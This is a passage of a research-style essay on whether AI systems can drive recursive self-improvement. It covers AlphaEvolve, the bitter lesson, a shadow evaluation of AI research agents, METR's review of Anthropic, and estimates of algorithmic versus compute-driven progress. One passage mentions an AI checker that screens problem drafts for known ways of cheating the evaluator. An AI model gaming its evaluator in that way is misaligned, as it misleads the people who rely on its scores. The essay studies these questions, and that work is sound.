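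Humans still partly designed the domain. Real and colleagues required every candidate to have one part to set up its memory, one to predict and one to learn, and to process one image at a time. No candidate could therefore contain convolution or batch normalisation, which were crucial to the best image classifiers of the time. More compute would not have found them, because they lay outside the domain. This clearly confirms the first premise, although the domain was deliberately simple and Real and colleagues explained how to extend it.

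**AlphaEvolve.** In Novikov and colleagues' system, a person defines the problem by supplying a starting program and an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve works out how to solve it. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|
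| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | Number of multiplications in an exact method | 48, down from 49 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Number of touching spheres that do not overlap | 593, up from 592 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Simulator using past workloads | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Google's Gemini models | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average |
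| Code for the attention step in a language model | Running time, with outputs checked against the original | 32% faster |

AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer for about 75 percent of them and improved on it for about 20 percent. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Davis complains that Google DeepMind did not publish how much human time, computing power or trial and error the results required. He also doubts that the matrix result matters much in practice. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so by his calculation the new method needs between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of real numbers, more than the 49 needed by the old method.

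Later work with AlphaEvolve kept the same division of labour. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

When a language model is trained, the candidates are all possible settings of the model's internal numbers, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. The evaluator measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. People chose the network's structure, the text and the evaluator, and gradient descent searched for the settings.

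GPT-3 is the hardest case for the argument from search. After seeing a few worked examples, it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80 percent of three-digit sums right, although nobody had built a search domain for arithmetic. Predicting text well enough requires some ability in everything that people write about. One well-chosen domain can therefore yield many abilities as compute grows, which weakens the idea that each advance requires someone to define a new domain.

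### The bitter lesson

The most forceful reply to the first premise comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more compute have proved far more effective than methods built on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researchers, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning instead.

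Sutton gives examples from four fields. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. Neural networks later performed even better with less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks.

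One objection is that each winning method still needed someone to define a domain worth searching. Deep Blue, the chess computer of 1997, judged positions by about 8,000 features that its designers had chosen. Modern vision networks use convolution, which assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton himself writes that compute became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with compute keep winning, but asks for which problems the lesson holds.

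The history supports Sutton on part of this question. The human contribution has shrunk a great deal. People gave Deep Blue 8,000 features, AlphaZero the rules, and MuZero little more than the results of games. Compute and learning have taken over most of the work of representing candidates and judging them at intermediate stages. This record is evidence against the view that people will always have to supply as much of the domain as they do now.

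But Sutton's examples all come from fields with a good evaluator, such as chess, where a program's wins and losses can be counted, and speech recognition, where a transcript can be checked against the spoken words. Success there is weak evidence about fields in which nobody can yet say what a good answer looks like. Researchers who follow his advice to rely on search and learning must also still find a general method that works, including which network to train and what to train it to do.

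### Searching for a better domain

A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that computers can search for domains too. Architecture search already does this to some extent. An outer search picks the network's structure, which determines the domain in which gradient descent looks for good weights.

The outer search needs an evaluator that is independent of the scores from the inner searches. If it used those scores, it would pick a domain whose evaluator gives every candidate full marks. Real and colleagues used an independent standard on a small scale. They formed 45 pairs from the ten kinds of image in CIFAR-10, searched with 36 of them and kept the other nine for choosing among the resulting programs. But they had to choose the images themselves and decide to judge the programs by accuracy.

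In mathematics, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires that a computer or a human expert be able to confirm that an AI-generated discovery is correct. A proof checker meets this requirement, but it doesn't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones. An outer search for fruitful areas of mathematics would need a way to score importance. For AI research, the natural standard is how capable the resulting models are. Benchmarks are an easy but imperfect measure of this, and success in real work is a better one that takes longer to observe.

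None of this proves that people must define every domain. Evolution produced human researchers, who can invent new domains, using a single standard of survival and reproduction. One overall standard may therefore be enough for any number of domains, if it accurately measures success. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of trials, so the resources each trial requires are important.

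Each trial in the outer search contains a complete inner search. AutoML-Zero's main experiments each used about 50,000 days of computing on a single processor core. Testing a thousand alternative sets of operations in the same way would take about 137,000 core-years. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate program in AlphaEvolve. At that rate, an inner search with 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 hours, and an outer search that compares 1,000 domains takes 100 million hours. If the inner search is the training of a large language model, even a few dozen trials may be infeasible.

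Smaller trials can reduce the computation needed. AutoML-Zero searched with compressed images of at most 256 numbers instead of the original 3,072, and its best program still worked on the full images. Small trials are useful only if what succeeds in them also succeeds in larger ones, and one good result with a simple program is little evidence that this holds for large models.

The calculation also assumes that the outer search has no information about which domains are promising. Human researchers have a sense of what might work, so they may need to try only a few domains. An AI system with the same judgement would not need a thousand trials either. The first premise is therefore correct, in that progress depends on finding domains as well as searching them. But it does not follow that people have to find them, so the argument still needs its third premise, that AI labour cannot replace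 the other inputs.

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide some evidence about how far AI systems can take over this work. They studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians usually had a clear goal but did not know how to put it in a form that AlphaEvolve could search productively. They worked this out by running an experiment, looking at what went wrong, and changing the problem or the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that this human work, not the automated search, is the bottleneck in discovery. Their aim was to design a better interface, and they did not compare the mathematicians with an AI system running the experiments alone.

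Before the study, experts at Google DeepMind had spent many months learning how to frame problems for AlphaEvolve. For kissing numbers, they found that asking for a program that improves an arrangement of spheres within a fixed time worked better than asking for the arrangement directly. Bäuerle and colleagues wrote such lessons into the instructions for an AI assistant. The assistant drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator from a short description of the problem, and another AI system checks the draft for known ways of cheating the evaluator. In internal tests, the first drafts were not always correct, partly because users had left out details.

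Once people have learned to frame problems well, the assistant makes that expertise easy to copy. Whether AI systems can acquire such expertise themselves depends on how well they do open-ended research, where nobody has worked out the lessons in advance.

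## Whether AI systems can choose their own research problems

According to the second premise of the argument from search, well-chosen problems are among the inputs that computing power does not supply. Testing this premise requires separating three abilities that people usually group together as "doing research". *Execution* is the ability to carry out an experiment someone has already specified. *Checking* is the ability to tell whether a result is correct. *Research taste* is the ability to decide which questions and methods deserve effort, and when to abandon one.

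Suppose a team's language model forgets its instructions in long conversations. Writing the code to compare two training methods is execution. Noticing that the difference in their results could be due to chance is checking. Deciding that the comparison is worth three weeks of computing takes taste, as does suspecting that the problem lies outside the training method.

Good research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to work on, reduces the compute needed to make progress. If a company can run 100 experiments a month and two of them usually lead to an improvement, someone who chooses well enough to get four improvements has helped as much as doubling the company's experimental compute would. But taste is hard to test, because it may take months to learn whether a direction was worth pursuing, and researchers rarely find out what the directions they neglected would have yielded.

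### An experiment with unpublished questions

Most tests of AI research ability avoid this difficulty by asking AI agents to improve their score on a predefined measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that the problems in these tests often do not resemble research on the most advanced models. Agents may solve textbook problems well but still be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already heavily optimised.

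Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

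Kirgis and colleagues devised a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote it then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing the model's internal numbers. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make TabPFN less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

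Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. Each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for graphics chips, its own computer and full access to the web. The agents could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. They initially had five days, and the researchers added a sixth after the agents reported that their papers were still too weak. The researchers otherwise intervened only to fix a software bug and to ask for more readable writing.

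The agents were good at execution. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and repaired it. In a survey beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The human authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

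The agents then stopped exploring too early. The personality agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and stopped after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper claiming that the model's internal workings held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a claim.

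The human authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. The reviewers criticised poorly motivated experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing that was very hard to follow, though they found a few minor results interesting. For example, the personality agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in unrelated situations, whereas training on the answers themselves can.

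The agents failed partly because they responded poorly to criticism. They repeatedly asked an AI reviewer for its opinion, and it never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the faults that the human experts later found, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents dealt with the minor complaints and added caveats to their claims, when they needed to start again with better data or a different method. This suggests that AI systems may be better at checking research than at deciding what to do next. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

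Lack of computing power does not explain the result either. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real dataset to work with, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

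Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent far longer on their research than the agents' six days. The agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have encouraged the unconvincing negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence.

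Some evidence suggests that better models would do better. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The rejections are therefore good evidence of what these agents could do in mid-2026, but not that judgement will stay a human task.

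People also made the most basic choice in the experiment, because the original authors supplied the questions. The experiment tested whether agents could choose methods and decide when to change course. An agent that does these things badly would probably also choose questions badly, but the experiment did not test that.

### When a score can replace judgement

AI agents have done much better on research problems with a clear measure of success. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week. AI agents then worked on the problem for more than 800 hours in total and came close to solving it. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent only about 80 hours on the problem. People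 had also chosen the problem, and the agents could measure each idea by how well the stronger model performed after training.

A good score reduces an agent's need for taste, because the agent can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the one that works without predicting which one will. Computing power can then replace judgement to some extent, as long as each trial takes little compute. In the TabPFN experiment, the agent had no score for whether its evidence answered the question.

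Software and mathematics are favourable fields for this reason. *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports on a review of 1,250 papers about AI self-improvement. The reviewers, from the University of California, Riverside and the Illinois Institute of Technology, found only limited self-improvement, in fields where a machine can verify the answers. They also warned that an AI system that grades its own work may reinforce confident mistakes.

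It is uncertain how much of AI development is like this. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, assumes that much of AI research is software engineering, such as making code more efficient and building and testing training experiments. If so, agents could take over most of the work while people kept making the few decisions that need taste. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Their results would matter less if most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores.

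OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" concerns well-defined research tasks. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September 2026, that it had reached this goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) quotes the definition as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live also objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

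Even if OpenAI judged itself fairly, its claim is only about carrying out tasks. Under OpenAI's definition, a person still defines the intern's tasks and decides which are worth doing. The claim is compatible with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents also completed days of engineering without help. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. To merit that name, the system should be able to choose at least some of its own projects.

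METR published a review of Anthropic in November 2026, after an investigation from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

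METR nevertheless concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose the problems. But outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### Friction inside AI companies

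In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development. He still expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because part of each gain will be lost to friction.

Some of this friction comes from having to pursue many goals at once. Agents are good at improving one measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a more accurate model is not always more useful to people. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. He estimates that in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. These gains are hard because they must not damage the model's other abilities.

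Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four of them. Fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar solutions. In the end, Lambert expects the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments to limit progress.

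Somebody has to decide which projects get computing power. A company may let agents run small experiments freely, but its leaders are unlikely to let them use billions of dollars' worth of chips without supervision. Lambert considers this a small but permanent source of friction.

In a September 2026 essay quoted by Antoine Buteau, Lambert later conceded that designing and testing experiments could soon become ten times faster, but not that forming hypotheses or building intuition could. By Amdahl's law, if forming hypotheses takes a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes 3.6 times faster. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues only partly supports this division between hypotheses and experiments. The agents began with sensible hypotheses but tested them badly, so designing good experiments may be harder to automate than Lambert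 allows.

A reader commenting on Interconnects raised probably the best objection, which is that the friction may be temporary. People may be unable to invent 400 tasks a day, but they would not need to if an AI system could divide up a large project well. The agents in the experiment already delegated work routinely. They rarely used other agents to start again from scratch, but that is a weakness in judgement that a better model might not have. Company leaders may also give AI systems larger budgets as the systems build a good record, though they could refuse for safety reasons.

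Friction alone does not prevent acceleration either. Suppose that without friction each round of AI improvement would make the next one 1.5 times as large. If friction wastes a fifth of that, each round is still 1.2 times as large as the one before. If it wastes two-fifths, each round is only 0.9 times as large, and the improvements shrink toward zero. Lambert's forecast requires losses that are large or that grow as companies add agents. He expects them to grow, but he gives examples, not measurements.

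*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published by thezvi, answers such arguments by citing METR's review of Anthropic, which found no clear bottlenecks. The review is weak evidence that friction is unimportant. Infobae reports that METR's claim covers only the next twelve months, and that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

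### What happens as the human share shrinks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research tasks as complements, with people moving to the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others. In this model, tasks that only humans can do put a ceiling on research. The model can also show how much research a limited supply of AI labour adds below that ceiling.

The table shows how much research would result if the human-only share fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, calculated from the paper's formula with its elasticity of substitution of 0.61. It gives research as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone, and AI labour as a multiple of the human workforce.

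| AI labour | Research with 10% human-only tasks | Research with 1% human-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 367 | 134,000 |

When AI labour is ten times the human workforce, automating more tasks makes almost no difference, because the same AI labour has to cover more work. When AI labour is 10,000 times the human workforce, the same change makes research about 25 times as productive. But raising AI labour from 10,000 times the human workforce to infinity adds little if people still have to do 10 percent of the tasks.

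Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI labour to become both cheaper and more capable. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour must more than double, and so must the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Otherwise each round of progress enables less research than the next round needs. The paper's main estimates are that doubling research effort multiplies the supply of AI labour by 2.1 and the ceiling by about 11. On these figures, the need for human researchers is much less of an obstacle than the cost of running AI systems.

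The estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent. Only the supply of AI labour grew too slowly in 37 percent, and only the ceiling rose too slowly in 7 percent. The paper warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experimental compute.

For research taste, the weakest part of the paper is how it estimates the human-only share. No full list of AI research tasks exists, so the paper uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes in half its attempts. The paper assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer, and it uses 96 tasks from METR's tests to estimate how task lengths vary. By this method, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining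 human work. Reducing the human-only share from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about two and a half doublings, or eleven months at the average pace METR has measured since 2023.

The time a task takes is a poor guide to how much taste it needs. An experienced researcher may see within a minute that an experiment is pointless. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do days of engineering but could not tell that their data were inadequate. The time horizon could therefore grow quickly while people still have to make many of the quick decisions that direct research.

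The model also assumes that displaced researchers are just as useful on the tasks that remain. When people do only 1 percent of the tasks, each of those tasks gets 100 times as many people as before. The extra people might be that useful for running interviews or labelling data, but a hundred people will not choose a research direction a hundred times as well as one. If the extra people didn't help at all, the ceiling would fall from 367 to about 37 with a human-only share of 10 percent, and from 134,000 to about 1,300 with a share of 1 percent.

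Even the lower ceilings allow research to accelerate enormously if AI labour is plentiful and nothing else is scarce. If research always needed human taste, it would eventually stop accelerating, but perhaps only after becoming hundreds of times faster. AI systems might also become better than any person at choosing research directions. The model counts this only as more efficient work on that one task, so it leaves out the possibility that superhuman taste could itself drive explosive acceleration.

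## How much past progress came from computing power, and whether its growth can last

Language models have improved partly because of better research and partly because companies have used more compute to train them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a rate that multiplies it by at least a million every ten years. The more progress has depended on this growth, the more a slowdown would matter, whether people or AI systems do the research.

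### Separating compute from algorithms

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the improvement that extra training compute does not explain. Economists infer technological progress in a similar way, from growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. If one company reached a certain test score in 2020 with 100 units of training compute, and another reached it in 2022 with 10, then algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

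Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to make such estimates from real models. The simpler way is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit one equation to many models, predicting each model's performance from its training compute and release date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same compute, researchers attribute the difference to algorithms.

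Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used an equation of this kind in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 months). At that rate, efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. They found that growth in compute still contributed more to performance than these efficiency gains did.

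Anson Ho, who led that study and also wrote the Epoch AI article, now points out a serious weakness in the study's equation, which assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the benefit of their methods will look like a benefit of compute. If small models get noticed only when they are unusually efficient, compute will look less useful than it is. Ho accepts a critic's calculation that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Drawing lines is also a problem because each line passes through only a handful of models, and some lines imply that efficiency grew 30,000-fold in a year.

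Other estimates cover more of the training process. A 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated 3.5-fold a year for pretraining and post-training together. Ho's best guess for all of training, including better data, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, though he says his answer might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, for models released between 2023 and 2025.

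Researchers call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute." If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The last column of the table shows compute's share of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale and assuming training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year | Compute's share |
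|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 59% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Pretraining and post-training | 3.5× | 55% |
| Epoch AI | All training, including data | 10× (2× to 50×) | 40% |
| MIRI | Models catching up with earlier ones | 16× to 60× | 27–35% |

Compute accounted for slightly more than half of past progress on the first two estimates, and less than half on the others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more figures close to the first row. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency grows about fourfold a year. Another study estimated threefold a year from the falling price of using openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. These similar figures give some support to the view that efficiency grows several-fold a year, but they don't show whether compute or efficiency contributed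 more.

The MIRI figures also measure something different from progress by the leading companies. A company behind the leaders can train its model on text from a larger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, so part of what looks like better algorithms in such cases is compute used earlier to train another model.

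### Testing the innovations one at a time

If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released at the end of 2024. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms are not very different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the progress that these differences don't seem to explain.

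The experiments began with a small Transformer that had 3.6 million adjustable numbers. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all current language models use this kind of network. The experiments replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
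|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a rule for transforming signals inside the network | GeLU, a simpler rule | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the network's numbers | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | Older schedules | Less than 1.05× |

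The improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once, the newer version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reversed one, though the separate results had led them to expect 3.55 times. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Including published estimates for innovations they could not test themselves, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

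They then repeated the comparison at different model sizes, training Transformers with up to 29 million adjustable numbers and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

This is because the two networks improve with compute at different rates. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can eliminate all prediction error. The removable part fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the Transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. At equal error, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as *C*^0.28, where *C* is now the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles the advantage. The improvements made since 2017 had almost no effect on the exponent.

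Gundlach and colleagues identify one other innovation that saves more at larger scales, a change in how developers divide extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending it mostly on bigger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow about equally, by a factor of ten in this example. The two rules give similar results at small scales but diverge as compute grows.

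Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. They estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplied training efficiency by 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, all algorithmic progress might multiply efficiency by 20. Ten years of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would multiply the transistor count by 32.

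These totals depend on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 operations and the budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs much less than large Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weak evidence of how large it has become.

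The share of gains that depend on scale could also be higher than 88 percent. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each piece of text, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that put the saving at 7-fold with 10^22 operations and 20-fold with 10^20. The papers' estimates differ, but in both the saving increases with compute.

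### Why compute and ideas are hard to separate

The Transformer was an idea that took little compute to invent. In the smallest experiments it reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight, but most of its value appeared only as companies trained larger models. Without the Transformer, the same growth in compute would have gone into LSTMs and achieved far less. The effects of the idea and the compute multiply, so it makes little sense to credit the gain to just one of them.

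The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year and never changes the algorithm. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extends the first trend might expect new ideas to keep producing gains at that rate, even though the gains came from added compute.

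Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for a software-only explosion. Suppose a model's capability equals its training compute, *T*, multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, *A*, but any quality above *T* is useless. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising *A* to 100 brings it to 10,000, and raising *A* to a million adds nothing. Doubling *T* would then quadruple capability, because it would also double the usable quality of the algorithms the company already had. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon reach the limit on useful algorithm quality, however clever they were.

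A shortage of compute can also keep researchers from finding an innovation. If a method saves 5 percent in a small test and 90 percent in a large one, a laboratory that can run only small tests may discard it. Forethought describes the possible algorithms as a series of pools that open up as compute grows. This dependence on compute could make an intelligence explosion more likely or less likely. If companies first increased their largest training runs from 10^27 to 10^32 operations, AI researchers might find many improvements that are useless today, even if compute then stopped growing.

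Cunningham and colleagues also raise the best objection to using this history as a guide. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with it and had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed amount. If chips became scarce, or if a company asked AI systems to improve themselves on the chips it already had, research might turn to methods that suit smaller training runs. University laboratories already do some of this work. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how much progress such research could make. LSTMs and Transformers may also differ for reasons unrelated to what companies were looking for.

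A comparison at constant compute supports part of this objection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies efficiency gains of two- to fivefold a year, or at least 32-fold over five years. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a total gain of only about tenfold after the switch to Transformers, at 2023 budgets. Most of the difference probably comes from better training data and post-training, which their experiments did not cover. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his article although training compute grew little. Progress is therefore possible without more compute, but it may depend on data, which can also run short.

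How much AI progress would slow if compute stopped growing depends on which of these estimates is right. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, and only efficiency kept growing, effective compute would grow at 42 percent of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, the pace would fall to 18 percent.

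### Chips, memory and power

According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's total capacity for AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Training compute has historically grown faster. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4- to 5-fold a year while total capacity grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of capacity has to rise by 21 to 52 percent a year. Starting from 1 percent, the run would need every AI chip in the world after 11 to 24 years. Companies can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but a model that takes several years to train will be out of date when it is finished. Data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so growth may already have slowed.

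Memory speed can also limit chips, because a chip has to fetch a model's numbers before it can calculate with them. Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, could do about 125 trillion operations a second and read 0.9 trillion bytes a second from memory. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, can do about 2,250 trillion operations and read about 8 trillion bytes a second. Arithmetic became 18 times as fast, but memory only 9 times. Comparing chips by operations per second therefore overstates the improvement for work that moves a lot of data per calculation, such as running a large model for a few users at a time.

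The chips also need electricity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. They thought this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Chips of the present type could also become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Together, these changes would allow 20,000 times as much computing, an increase that would take just over eight years at a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year.

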